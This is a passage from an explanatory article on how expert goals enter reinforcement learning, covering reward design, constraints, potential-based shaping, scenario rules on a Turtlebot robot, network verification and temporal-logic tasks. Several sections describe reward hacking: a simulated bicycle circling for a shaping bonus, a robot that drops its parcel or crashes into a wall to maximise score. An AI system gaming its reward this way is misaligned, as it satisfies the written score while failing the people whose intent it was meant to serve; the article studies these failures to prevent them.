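# Specifying expert knowledge and operational goals for reinforcement learning

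## What an expert specification is and where it enters reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program improves at a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes its behaviour to earn higher scores. Engineers use the method to control robots, cooling plants and fusion experiments, and AI companies use it to train language models. In every case, somebody has to decide what counts as doing well and write it in a form a computer can apply. A specification is any explicit statement of wanted behaviour that is used in training. It can be a formula for the score, a limit, a rule, a statement in temporal logic (a formal language for order and time), or a rubric (a weighted list of criteria for a good answer). The content of an expert specification comes from people who know the job, such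 as engineers, operators or physicians.

Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, notes that many researchers never have to choose a score, because they report results on established benchmarks that already define one. In a real application, the choice of score is a major factor in whether the project succeeds.

A robot that carries parcels across an office floor illustrates the basic terms. Its owner wants it to reach the right door, to get there quickly, and not to swing left and right on the way. Time runs in steps of, say, half a second. At each step, the robot's *state* consists of its position, the direction it faces, the distances to nearby obstacles and the bearing of the door. It then takes an *action*, which is to drive forward, turn left or turn right. The *policy* is the trained decision rule that maps what the system observes to what it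 does. In most current work, it is a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. The action and chance (a wheel may slip) determine the next state, and the *reward function* scores the step. Researchers call this arrangement a Markov decision process.

The definitions apply beyond robots. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) gives the same definitions for systems whose state is the text of a dialogue and whose actions are words or calls to other software. One environment can also support any number of tasks, because changing the reward function gives the same robot on the same floor a different task.

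Suppose the reward is 100 at the step when the robot reaches the door and 0 at every other step. Training aims to maximize the *discounted return*, which is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ is a number a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, arriving at step 20 gives a return of 100 × 0.99²⁰, or about 82, and arriving at step 60 gives about 55. The robot is therefore rewarded for speed, although nobody specified speed as a goal. Four wasted turns at the start, however, only lower the return from about 82 to about 79, a difference that can easily disappear in the noise of training. An owner who minds this dithering, perhaps because people in the corridor cannot tell which way the robot will go, has to specify that separately.

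Training usually happens in simulation, where collisions do no damage and the robot can practice faster than in real time. The simulated robot at first moves more or less at random. After each batch of *episodes* (attempts from a starting position to some end), the training program adjusts the network so that actions that led to higher returns become more likely. Engineers then move the finished policy to the real robot.

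### Two senses of safety

The owner's three wishes are operational goals because they concern how well the robot does the job. Not running into people is a safety goal in the everyday sense, because it concerns avoiding harm. The two kinds of goal often compete. In *System III*, Barez, Hasanbieg and Abbate (2023) wrote experts' safety knowledge as logical formulas and rewarded simulated robots for satisfying them. Their method satisfied the constraints at a rate of 0.95, against 0.16 for PPO, a standard learning algorithm with no constraints. But its return was lower, at 0.75 on a scale where PPO's was 1.0. Operational goals also compete with one another. For example, driving faster can make the ride less smooth.

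Computer scientists who prove theorems about programs use the word "safety" differently. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) recalls the informal definitions behind his 1977 paper, in which safety concerns what a program may do and liveness concerns what it must eventually do. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave a formal definition of liveness and presented it with one of safety. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. If a run violates a *safety property*, some finite beginning of the run already contains the violation, and no continuation can repair it. For a *liveness property*, every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies the property.

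"The robot never touches a wall" is a safety property, because one touch violates it permanently. "The robot eventually reaches the door" is a liveness property, because a robot that has wandered for an hour may still arrive. Most real requirements mix the two, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, the safety part is the set of runs that never reach a point after which P can no longer be satisfied. The liveness part is the set of runs that either satisfy P or do reach such a point. Only the runs in P belong to both sets. The second set is a liveness property because any finite beginning of a run either can still be continued to satisfy P or has already reached such a point, so it always has a continuation in the set.

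The formal distinction between safety and liveness differs from the everyday one. Take the rule "never turn left directly after turning right, or right directly after turning left". Two consecutive steps can break it irreversibly, so it is formally a safety property, but its purpose is efficiency and breaking it hurts nobody. Alpern and Schneider's own examples of safety properties include "first come, first served", which concerns fairness. Conversely, "after a collision the robot eventually calls for help" protects people but is formally a liveness property. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. For example, "reach the door within sixty steps" is a safety property because any violation can be observed by step sixty-one.

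Training uses only finite runs. A program can detect a safety violation at the step where it happens and penalize it there. No finite run can violate a requirement to reach a goal eventually, so in practice engineers end the episode after a set number of steps and reward reaching the goal before then. Discounting has a similar effect because it makes reaching the goal late worth less than reaching it early.

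### Where knowledge can enter

Engineers put expert knowledge into the reward function, but they also put a good deal of it into the observations, the action space and the rules for starting and ending episodes, often without saying so. *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* (2024) reports tests that removed these task-specific design choices from standard robot benchmarks one at a time. On one task, the full design scored 7,554. The score fell to 5,237 with a sparse reward in place of the detailed one, to 705 without the rule that ends an episode early, to 67 without the prepared action space, and to 0 without the prepared observations. On this task, then, three other choices mattered more than the reward. The pattern is not universal (on another task, starting every episode from the same state helped a little), but *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design*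 (2025), which reviews studies of such choices, finds a consensus that they affect training performance.

The choice of inputs limits what the rest of the specification can express. A basic reward function depends only on the current state and action. If the delivery robot's state does not include its previous action, such a reward cannot penalise turning back and forth, because it gives a turn the same value whether or not it reverses the previous one. Anyone who wants to penalise this behaviour must first add the previous action to the state.

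Expert knowledge can also enter through the set of allowed actions. An *action mask* is a function m(s, a) that equals 1 if the policy may take action a in state s and 0 if it may not. Engineers have mostly used masks to rule out impossible moves. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) extends them to experts' rules of thumb and to actions that are provably best. For the delivery robot, a mask could remove "turn left" after a right turn. Masks require the computer to detect when a rule applies, which is not always possible. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers Sudoku puzzles presented as images. The rules of Sudoku concern digits in cells, but the learner receives only pixels, so the system must also learn to recognize the digits from the pixels.

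Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, warn that bonuses and penalties also interact with when an episode ends. A bonus at every step can lead the agent to put off the end, and a penalty at every step can lead it to end the episode as soon as possible. Suppose that arriving and crashing both end the episode, and that the delivery robot loses 1 point per step, loses 20 for a crash, and gets nothing for arriving. Without discounting, a robot sixty steps from the door does best by driving into the nearest wall, because reaching the door would lose it 60 points.

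An expert can also supply the starting policy. In *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, Silva and Gombolay (2019) write a person's if-then rules directly into the weights of a network called a ProLoNet. The network follows those rules from its first episode and can then improve on them through training. The last entry point, constraints, needs some mathematics and is covered below.

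Any of these can contain two kinds of expert knowledge. *Goal specification* describes the outcome that is wanted, such as "be at the door within sixty steps". *Method guidance* describes how to reach it, such as "face the door before driving off", which is bad guidance if the door is behind a partition and the only route to it starts in the opposite direction. Gupta, Pacchiano and Zhai (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, observe that in principle a reward only needs to state the task, but in practice engineers often add hints about how to complete it.

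A rule's wording does not always show whether it is part of the goal or guidance for learning. If the owner dislikes back-and-forth turns in themselves, the ban on them is part of the goal. If an engineer adds the same ban because the robot will probably learn faster with it, the ban is guidance, and the owner would be happy for the robot to break it whenever that gets the parcel there sooner. The difference matters most when the expert is wrong. Training can correct mistaken guidance in a starting policy, but it cannot correct the same mistake in a mask, because the policy never gets to try the forbidden action. A mistake in the goal is worse still, because successful training will reproduce it in the robot's behavior.

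### The constrained problem

The simplest way to include the owner's dislike of dithering in the training program is to subtract a penalty, with some weight w, from the reward at every back-and-forth turn. If w is too small, the robot keeps dithering, and if it is too large, the robot may avoid turning even where it needs to. An engineer can find a good weight for one such wish by trying a few values, but when there are several wishes, their weights interact.

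Roy and Girgis's team at the game company Ubisoft measured how much harder it becomes to find good penalty weights as requirements are added. Their simulated character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden ground 99% of the time, and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven values for each penalty weight. With only the first requirement, all seven weights satisfied it, and many also gave good performance on the main task. With the first two, 2 of the 49 combinations produced a policy that met both requirements and still performed well. With all three, none of the 343 combinations did. The result shows that a search of 343 complete training runs can fail to find good weights, though a finer grid might have found some.

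The alternative is to keep the wishes out of the reward. A *constraint cost* is a count or measure of rule violations that has its own account and its own limit. In the standard form, which *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) sets out, J(π) is the expected discounted return of a policy π, Cₖ(π) is its expected discounted cost of type k, and dₖ is the limit for that cost. The constrained problem is then:

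maximise J(π) over all policies π, subject to Cₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for k = 1, …, K.

A policy that exceeds any limit is out, however high its return. Among those that remain, the one with the highest return wins.

A common solution brings back the penalties but lets the training program set their weights. Each cost gets a multiplier λₖ, and the policy trains on the reward minus the sum of λₖ times the costs. The program raises a multiplier when its cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below, which shifts training back toward the main task. The expert has to supply only the limits. Roy and colleagues make these easy to state by setting each cost to 1 at steps where the behaviour occurs and 0 at all others. The average cost per step is then the frequency of the behaviour, so "back-and-forth turns in at most 1% of steps" is entered as 0.01.

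They also remark that researchers had used constraints almost exclusively for safety in the everyday sense. The formula doesn't require this, since a limit on dithering has the same form as a limit on collisions.

This guarantee is weak, though, because the constraint holds only for an expected value. A policy can meet a 1% limit by dithering badly in a few deliveries and not at all in the others, whereas a safety property in the formal sense must hold in every run. The two requirements are equivalent, apart from events of probability zero, only when costs are never negative and the limit is zero. The limit also applies to the policy that solves the problem, and training may produce a different one.

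### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

A reward for arrival has the advantage of specifying little beyond the goal, but it comes late. A robot that moves at random may need thousands of episodes to reach the door, and every reward is zero until it does. *Reward shaping* adds intermediate rewards to make the task easier to learn. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ) describes it as a method of incorporating domain knowledge. Reward shaping is the most common way to give method guidance, but it can go badly wrong.

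Klassen's (2016) *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on a 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, uses a toy bicycle to show how a bonus meant to speed up learning can reward riding back and forth. The bicycle starts at the first of four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the fourth. Each move along the row loses 1 point, the final move into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting, so riding straight to the goal earns −3 + 100 = 97. A designer then adds a bonus of 3 for every move along the row towards the goal, which raises the total for the straight ride to 106. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back still loses 1, so each trip forward and back gains 1 point. The rider can therefore always earn more by going back and forth for longer before riding to the goal. Two hundred of these extra moves bring the total to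 206, and two thousand bring it to 1,106.

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle with a reward for driving towards the goal and no penalty for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

The remedy is to make the bonus reversible. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which expresses how promising the state is, and pay the difference in potential at each move from s to s':

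F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

In Klassen's example, the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has potential 9. A move forward along the row still brings a bonus of 3, but a move back now brings −3. Moving forward and back earns (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, the same as without a bonus. The straight ride earns 106, as it did with the plain bonus, and no other route now earns more.

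The general argument adds up the bonuses along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, each with its discount:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, leaving only the terms for the first and last states. The policy does not control the starting state. The term for the final state is zero if the designer sets Φ to zero wherever an episode can end. In a task without an end, that term approaches zero as n grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the policy that was best before is still best.

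The same holds at each decision. Let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Shaping changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) does not depend on the action, the ranking of actions in s stays the same. Klassen adds that the identity holds for any policy, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

The condition on endings is easy to overlook. If a crash ends the episode and the potential is high near the door, a robot that crashes one metre short of the door keeps a bonus that a robot crashing at the start does not get. Klassen's bicycle can have a potential of 9 at the goal only because a ride cannot end anywhere else.

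The ideal potential is the best achievable return from each state. Shaping with it would make every optimal return zero and learning very easy, but anyone who already had those values would not need to train, so an expert's estimate can be used instead. In one of the slides' test problems, a learner crosses a grid where each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction, and each step gives a reward of −1. The estimate is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In a harder version, the learner has to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential is −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where t is a rough count of the steps needed to go straight to the goal and n is the number of subgoals already achieved. Neither estimate has to be accurate, because a poor one can slow learning but doesn't change which policy is best.

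Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, lists three desirable properties for a reward function: invariance, interpretability and informativeness. The theorem guarantees only invariance. A constant potential satisfies it but, without discounting, gives a bonus of zero at every step. The theorem also doesn't determine which policy a learner will reach after finite training, and as Roy and colleagues note, current algorithms don't guarantee finding the best one. This may be partly why practitioners have been slow to adopt the technique. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most studies of it stayed with grid worlds and other small systems, while work on robots relied mainly on ordinary bonuses tuned by hand.

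### Reward hacking

The circling bicycle is a case of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the written specification while failing the intention behind it. Shaping is only one possible cause. For example, the office programmer might give the delivery robot 100 points when the weight sensor in its tray reads zero, because it reads zero once somebody has taken the parcel. Training may then produce a policy that earns a high return by braking hard at the first corner so that the parcel slides onto the floor.

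Adding a potential function doesn't help here, because the theorem shows that it leaves the best policy unchanged, and the best policy for this reward is to drop the parcel as early as possible. A constraint on hard braking might help until training produces another way to empty the tray. The programmer needs to define delivery better, for example by giving the reward only when the recipient confirms having the parcel in hand.

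## A navigation robot trained with scenario rules

A real robot dithered in much the same way as the delivery robot. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022) trained a small wheeled robot to reach targets without a map. They found that even policies that nearly always reached their targets wasted time and energy on the way, so they wrote three rules against this waste and added them to the training. Each rule is a short program in a style that software engineers had developed two decades earlier for systems written by hand.

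*Scenario-based programming* builds software from separate rules, called scenarios, each covering one thing that the system should do or must not do. The program runs as a series of events. Before each event, every scenario declares which events it requests, which it blocks, and which it waits for without requesting. A selection mechanism then triggers one event that at least one scenario requests and no scenario blocks. The scenarios that requested or waited for this event move on and make new declarations, while the rest keep their old ones.

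The usual example is a water tank. One scenario waits for the event WATER LOW and then requests ADD HOT three times. Another waits for WATER LOW and requests ADD COLD three times. These scenarios don't specify the order of the hot and cold doses, so the tank may receive three doses of hot water and then three of cold. An engineer who wants a steadier temperature can leave both scenarios unchanged and add a third called *stability*, which requests nothing. It blocks ADD COLD until ADD HOT has happened, then blocks ADD HOT until ADD COLD has happened, and so on. After WATER LOW, ADD HOT and ADD COLD are both requested, but *stability* blocks ADD COLD, so the mechanism triggers ADD HOT. *Stability* then blocks ADD HOT instead, so the mechanism triggers ADD COLD, and the six doses alternate.

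Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that a learned policy could take over control of the tank and choose each dose, while *stability* would still catch two doses of the same kind in a row.

### Three wasteful habits

The robot is a Turtlebot 3, a fairly cheap platform that is common in research. Its policy is a small neural network with nine inputs: seven distance readings from laser sensors, and the direction and distance of the target. It chooses among three actions, which are to move forward, turn left by 30° or turn right by 30°. Until the episode ends, the reward at each step is

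Rₜ = 3 × (distₜ₋₁ − distₜ) − 0.001,

where distₜ is the distance to the target at step t. Reaching the target earns 1 and a collision loses 1.

A step that brings the robot 0.1 closer earns 0.299, and a step that takes it 0.1 further away loses 0.301. The distance term, much like the potentials described above, cancels out when the robot returns to where it started, so driving in circles gains nothing. But a turn on the spot loses only 0.001. A hundred pointless turns lose 0.1, a tenth of the bonus for arriving, so even with discounting, the robot has only a weak incentive to learn to avoid them.

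With this reward alone, the team could train policies that reached the target without a collision in about 95% of attempts, but the engineers observed three unwanted behaviors. The robot sometimes turned left and right on the spot, made a long series of right turns when a few left turns would have been enough (or the reverse), or failed to drive forward when the target was straight ahead and the way was clear.

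### From a blocked event to a cost

Corsi and Yerushalmi's team gave each of the robot's three actions its own event and ran the scenarios alongside the simulator. An ordinary scenario-based program prevents blocked events from happening, but during training the robot performs a blocked action anyway and the program counts a violation.

The rule against back-and-forth turning waits for all three events and requests none. After a left turn it blocks right turns, after a right turn it blocks left turns, and a forward move clears the blocks. If the robot goes forward, left, left, right, right, forward, both right turns are violations. The second one counts because the published code adds a block on left turns after the first right turn without removing the block on right turns. After one reversal, both directions are blocked, and every further turn is a violation until the robot moves forward.

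This rule depends on the robot's previous action, which is not among the policy network's nine inputs. The scenario program records that action and assigns the cost. The network has to learn, from its current readings alone, to choose turns that it will not soon reverse.

The second rule limits turns in the same direction to seven in a row, or 210°. The third blocks turns in either direction when the target is straight ahead and the path to it is clear. Events include the robot's sensor readings so that the rule can check these conditions.

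Each time the robot takes an action that a rule blocks, that rule's constraint cost goes up by 1. Every rule has its own cost and its own limit.

Letting the robot break the rules during training avoids a problem with removing the forbidden actions, which can leave the learning algorithm with nothing to learn from. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) reports an experiment with masks based on rules that a program had extracted from the agent's own behaviour. When a mask left only one action, that action had a probability of 1, so the algorithm learned nothing from the step. Masks were active in 37% to 74% of training steps. In *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (2026), constraints imposed only after training stopped the violations but made the controllers perform worse and less consistently. Controllers trained under the constraints completed the task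 without that loss.

### Choosing the price of a violation

The group's earlier method also let the learner break rules, but the penalty was fixed. Yerushalmi and Amir's team tried it on Aurora, a policy that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. To make Aurora leave room for other senders, they wrote one scenario that blocked a third consecutive increase in the sending rate. Whenever Aurora took the blocked action, the program replaced its reward for that step with a penalty of 4.5.

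The rule cut violations from between 9% and 11% of steps to about 0.34%, and the final reward was similar. But training took about 40,000 epochs (rounds of training) to reach a good policy, compared with about 3,000 without the rule. The team also had to find the penalty by trial and error. Penalties below 2 were too small to make Aurora follow the rule, and penalties of 10 or more disrupted learning of the main task. These thresholds apply only to Aurora's reward scale, so another system would need a new search, and each additional rule might too.

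For the robot, Corsi and Yerushalmi's team switched to the Lagrangian method, in which the training program adjusts the multipliers itself. They found that the plain version of this method reduced violations but never reached a high success rate. Early in training, the robot breaks the rules constantly, so the multipliers grow quickly, and the policy may learn to avoid violations without learning to reach the target.

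Their main remedy was to normalise the multipliers. The program divides each raw multiplier by twice the sum of all of them and gives the remaining weight to the reward. Suppose the raw multipliers for the three rules are 1, 1 and 2. Twice their sum is 8, so the normalised values are 1/8 = 0.125, 0.125 and 2/8 = 0.25. They add up to 0.5, which leaves 0.5 for the reward. If all three raw multipliers grow tenfold, the normalised values stay the same. With these weights, one back-and-forth turn carries the same penalty as losing 0.125/0.5 = 0.25 points of reward, a quarter of the bonus for arriving.

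The paper describes one half as an upper limit on the rules' combined weight, but its formula gives them exactly half as soon as any raw multiplier is above zero. Introducing the rules gently therefore depends on the other adjustments. The multipliers stay at zero until the robot has succeeded in more than 60% of the last 100 episodes, then change at a tenth of the policy's learning rate, so the robot learns to reach targets before it learns to avoid waste.

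### Fewer violations and more arrivals

The team trained policies from more than 100 random starting points for each method. The average success rate levelled off at about 87% with the reward alone and about 95% with all three rules. Three kinds of turns fell to almost none per episode: back-and-forth turns from about 13, excessive turns from about 3, and turns with a clear path ahead from about 17. A physical Turtlebot behaved much like the simulated one.

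The comparison with the older method is less convincing. The team compared success rates against a fixed penalty of 1.0 per violation, and rule-breaking against a fixed penalty of 0.05. A large penalty is likely to hurt success and a small one is likely to allow violations, so these tests show only how the older method fails with a badly chosen penalty.

The success rate may be higher because the rule against reversing a turn, though meant to reduce wasted movement, also removes a cause of failure. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022), a companion study of the same kind of robot, notes that a left turn followed by a right turn returns the robot to exactly the same position and heading. If the policy always chooses the same action for the same readings, it will repeat the two turns forever and never arrive. During training, the policy picks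 its actions partly at random, which eventually frees the robot but uses up steps.

### What the network verifier found

An average over episodes can hide rare violations, so the group looked for them with Marabou, a *network verifier*. The engineer specifies a range of inputs and an unwanted behaviour, and the program searches for an input in that range that makes the neural network behave that way. If the search finishes without finding one, this proves that no input in the range produces the behaviour, but if it runs out of time, the answer is unknown.

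To check a rule about consecutive turns, the verifier must examine the network's outputs at two successive steps, and the sensor readings at those steps must be consistent with each other. Amir and Corsi's team solved this by spacing the seven sensors 30° apart, the same angle as one turn, so after a turn six readings move over by one place and only one is new.

They applied the verifier to 780 networks that had trained without scenario rules and succeeded at least 96% of the time. They checked for three kinds of collision and three kinds of endless turning, and 778 networks failed at least one check. Among the 260 networks trained with PPO, the standard algorithm that Corsi and Yerushalmi's team also built on, 214 could get stuck turning left and right forever. The verifier also helped compare the two networks that passed. One needed twice as much distance to the nearest obstacle as the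 other before it would drive forward, which tends to make its routes longer.

Corsi and Yerushalmi's team then checked 60 networks trained with the reward alone and 60 trained with all three rules, allowing 36 hours for each query:

| Rule | Training | Violation found | Proved to hold | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No back-and-forth turns | Reward alone | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| No back-and-forth turns | With rules | 22 | 38 | 0 |
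| No turns larger than 180° | Reward alone | 51 | 0 | 9 |
| No turns larger than 180° | With rules | 0 | 41 | 19 |
| No turning when the path is clear | Reward alone | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| No turning when the path is clear | With rules | 9 | 34 | 17 |

The verifier proved each rule for more than half of the rule-trained networks, but could not prove any rule for any baseline network. Still, 22 of the 60 rule-trained networks could make the back-and-forth turn, although such turns had almost disappeared from training. A limit on the average number of violations allows rare ones, and the verifier also checks sensor readings that seldom or never came up in training. It found no violation of the second rule in any rule-trained network, but it timed out on 19 of them, so those cases remain undecided. Based on the published counts, the number of networks with proofs for all three rules could be anywhere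 from 0 to 34.

These results do not support the promise in the paper's introduction of policies that "strictly adhere to these user-defined constraints". The limitations section is more accurate, acknowledging that the method gives no complete guarantee. *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Scenario-Based Modeling* (Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the Aurora study, uses the more careful phrase "more likely to adhere".

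The team also verified only networks with a success rate above 85%, applying the same cutoff to both groups to make the comparison fair. The table therefore has no results for weaker networks. The paper presents the checked rules as safety properties, which they are in the formal sense, but none of the three queries tested whether the robot could hit a wall.

In later work, members of the group treated training as only one step towards reliable behaviour. Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, trained 5,000 policies to steer a simulated camera capsule through a colon. Their Lagrangian method used a single cost function for touching the wall. They then checked the 300 most successful policies against four rules about not steering towards a nearby wall, and three policies passed all four.

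In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) picked the best five of more than 250 networks trained for a simple navigation task. None of the five had a collision in 100 random trials, but the verifier found a possible collision for each network. The team added a separate program that can override the policy while it runs. This program switches on only in situations where the verifier could not prove the policy safe.

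### More rules, and advice about performance

Corsi and Yerushalmi's team tested one rule and three rules, and left larger numbers to future work. Roy and colleagues trained a video-game character with up to five constraints. Training could satisfy each of the five on its own, but with all five at once, the character obeyed them and failed completely to reach its goal. Their form of normalisation lets the constraints take nearly all the weight, which left almost none for the main task. They solved this by adding a further constraint that the character reach its goal in 99% of episodes. They then weighted the main reward by its own weight or the new constraint's multiplier, whichever was larger. With that change, the character reached its goal and kept to all five limits. The method also worked with four constraints in a larger and more varied game world, though training there took up to 50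 million steps.

The normalisation for the Turtlebot avoids this problem by reserving half the weight for the reward, but all the rules must share the other half. With three equally weighted rules, each gets about 0.167, and the penalty for a violation equals a third of a point of reward. With ten, each gets 0.05, and the penalty falls to a tenth of a point. The robot might then break a rule if following it means giving up more reward than that, however high the rule's raw multiplier climbs.

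It is also uncertain how much such rules improve performance on the task itself. Aurora's rule added a new requirement, fairness to other senders, and Yerushalmi and Amir's team left open whether expert advice aimed at performance would produce better results than a system could learn on its own. The rise in the Turtlebot's success rate from 87% to 95% is evidence that such advice can, but it comes from only one task. The paper reports success rates and violations but not the time or energy per trip, which the rules were meant to reduce.

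Carmel and Katz (2023), in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, tested advice of this kind on three systems. They labelled examples of an existing policy's actions as desirable or undesirable instead of writing scenarios. They used the labels to build a *decision tree*, a chain of yes-or-no tests, and then retrained the policy with a lower reward for every action the tree classed as undesirable.

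In Aurora, the unwanted action was slowing down when the network was almost free of delays and losses. Its share of all actions fell by about 60%, and the average reward generally rose as the penalty became harsher. For traffic lights at a simulated junction, the unwanted action was giving a green light to empty lanes while cars waited in others. It became 89% less frequent, and the reward also rose. In the game Snake, the unwanted action was turning away from an apple with no obstacle nearby. It became 93% less frequent, but performance fell by about 1.5%.

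Carmel and Katz attribute the loss in Snake to an overly harsh penalty. The advice may also have been slightly wrong. A long snake sometimes has to take a detour to avoid trapping itself, and a rule that considers only nearby obstacles would count that detour as a mistake.

Results like these make it important to know what each rule contributes. *Categorizing methods for integrating machine learning with executable specifications* (Harel, Yerushalmi and colleagues, 2023) lists measuring this, and estimating a rule's value before adding it, among the problems still to solve. The Turtlebot experiments allow a rough comparison, since the success rate was about 95% both with only the rule against back-and-forth turns and with all three rules. The other two rules removed the habits they targeted but did not noticeably help the robot reach its destination.

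## Robots given ordered tasks in temporal logic

The Turtlebot's rules restricted single moves and short runs of moves. Many jobs also require steps to be done in a certain order. In the running example of *Reward Machines* (2020), a robot must get coffee from a machine and then bring it to the office without breaking any decorations on the way. The robot moves from square to square and picks up coffee when it enters the machine's square.

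*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) expresses such a task as a formula. Its building blocks are propositions, statements that are true or false at each step, such as *coffee* (the robot is at the coffee machine). Besides "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), it has operators for time:

- G p ("always"): p is true now and at every later step.
- F p ("eventually"): p is true now or at some later step.
- p U q ("until"): q is true at some step, and p is true at every step before it.

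The robot's task becomes

F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬plant.

The nesting enforces the order. The unnested formula F coffee ∧ F office would also accept a robot that visits the office before getting the coffee. Formally, the part about coffee is a liveness property and the part about plants is a safety property.

The English request doesn't specify whether the robot must still avoid the plants after delivering the coffee. G ¬plant requires the robot to avoid them forever, whereas ¬plant U (coffee ∧ (¬plant U office)) requires this only until the coffee is delivered. The engineer or language model translating the request has to choose between the two.

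### Why the reward needs a memory

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) works through one run of the coffee task without the plants. The robot starts at square (4, 6), moves left to the coffee machine at (3, 6), returns to (4, 6), and moves down twice to the office at (4, 4). It should receive a reward of 1. A robot that goes straight down from (4, 6) makes the same last move but should receive 0 because it has no coffee.

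A reward that depends only on the current position and move must be the same for both robots. If entering the office earns a reward, the robot does best to skip the coffee. A bonus for entering the coffee machine's square doesn't solve the problem, because the robot could collect it repeatedly. A policy that depends only on position has the same problem. At (4, 6), the robot has to turn left on its first visit and go down on its second, but its position is the same both times.

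A *reward machine* supplies the missing memory. It is a finite automaton that tracks progress through the task and pays reward according to the stage reached. For coffee, office and plants, it needs four states:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: no coffee yet | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀: no coffee yet | plant | u₃: plant damaged | 0 |
| u₁: carrying coffee | office | u₂: delivered | 1 |
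| u₁: carrying coffee | plant | u₃: plant damaged | 0 |

Any other event leaves the state unchanged, and the episode ends when the machine reaches u₂ or u₃. The machine therefore implements the "until" version of the task. Its events come from a *labelling function*, a program that determines which propositions are true after each move.

The policy now receives both the position and the machine state. At (4, 6), it can learn to go left in u₀ and down in u₁. The reward is again a function of the current state and action, so standard algorithms apply.

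This task needs little memory. On a grid of 12 by 9 squares, the 108 positions become 216 combinations of position and active machine state. But the number of machine states grows quickly when the robot can complete the steps in any order. A robot that must collect coffee and mail in either order needs four active states (nothing, coffee, mail, both), and each further item doubles the number. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) tested tasks of this kind and found that its learners needed fewer training steps when they were given the machine's structure.

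### Wishes that no reward over the given states can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a reward based on the current state and action (a Markov reward) can express. They considered tasks stated as a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours, or a ranking of trajectories. Markov rewards can express many tasks of each type, but the team proved that each type also includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

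A small example shows why. A robot passes through two corridors and can keep left or right in each. The staff don't mind which side it chooses, as long as it is the same side both times. Let a reward pay a_L or a_R in the first corridor and b_L or b_R in the second. Both consistent choices must earn the maximum M:

a_L + b_L = M and a_R + b_R = M.

Adding the two equations and regrouping gives (a_L + b_R) + (a_R + b_L) = 2M, so the two inconsistent choices also earn M on average. Since neither can earn more than M, both earn exactly M, and the reward cannot discourage them.

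*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that a Markov reward can make a set of policies optimal, and no others, only if the set contains every policy that can be formed by choosing from a fixed list of allowed actions in each state. The goal "always go in the same direction" breaks this rule. Any requirement to act randomly, such as playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, also breaks it, because a policy that always plays rock would score just as well.

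These results depend on what the designer includes in the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that adding information to the state can resolve such a counterexample. If the state in the second corridor includes the side used in the first, the designer can reward the agent for using the same side again. Abel and Dabney's team also developed algorithms that build a suitable Markov reward or report that none exists. These run in polynomial time, so their running time grows moderately with the size of the problem.

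### Measuring how nearly a robot obeys

LTL has no measurements and no seconds. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) adds both. Its basic statements are inequalities about measured quantities, and its temporal operators carry time intervals, so G[0,1] means "throughout the next second". Each formula also has a *robustness score*, which measures how far a signal is from violating the formula or, if the score is negative, from satisfying it. Meng, Chen and Fan (2025), in *TGPO*, give the standard rules:

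- The score of an inequality μ ≥ 0 is the value of μ.
- "Not" reverses the sign, and "and" takes the lower of two scores.
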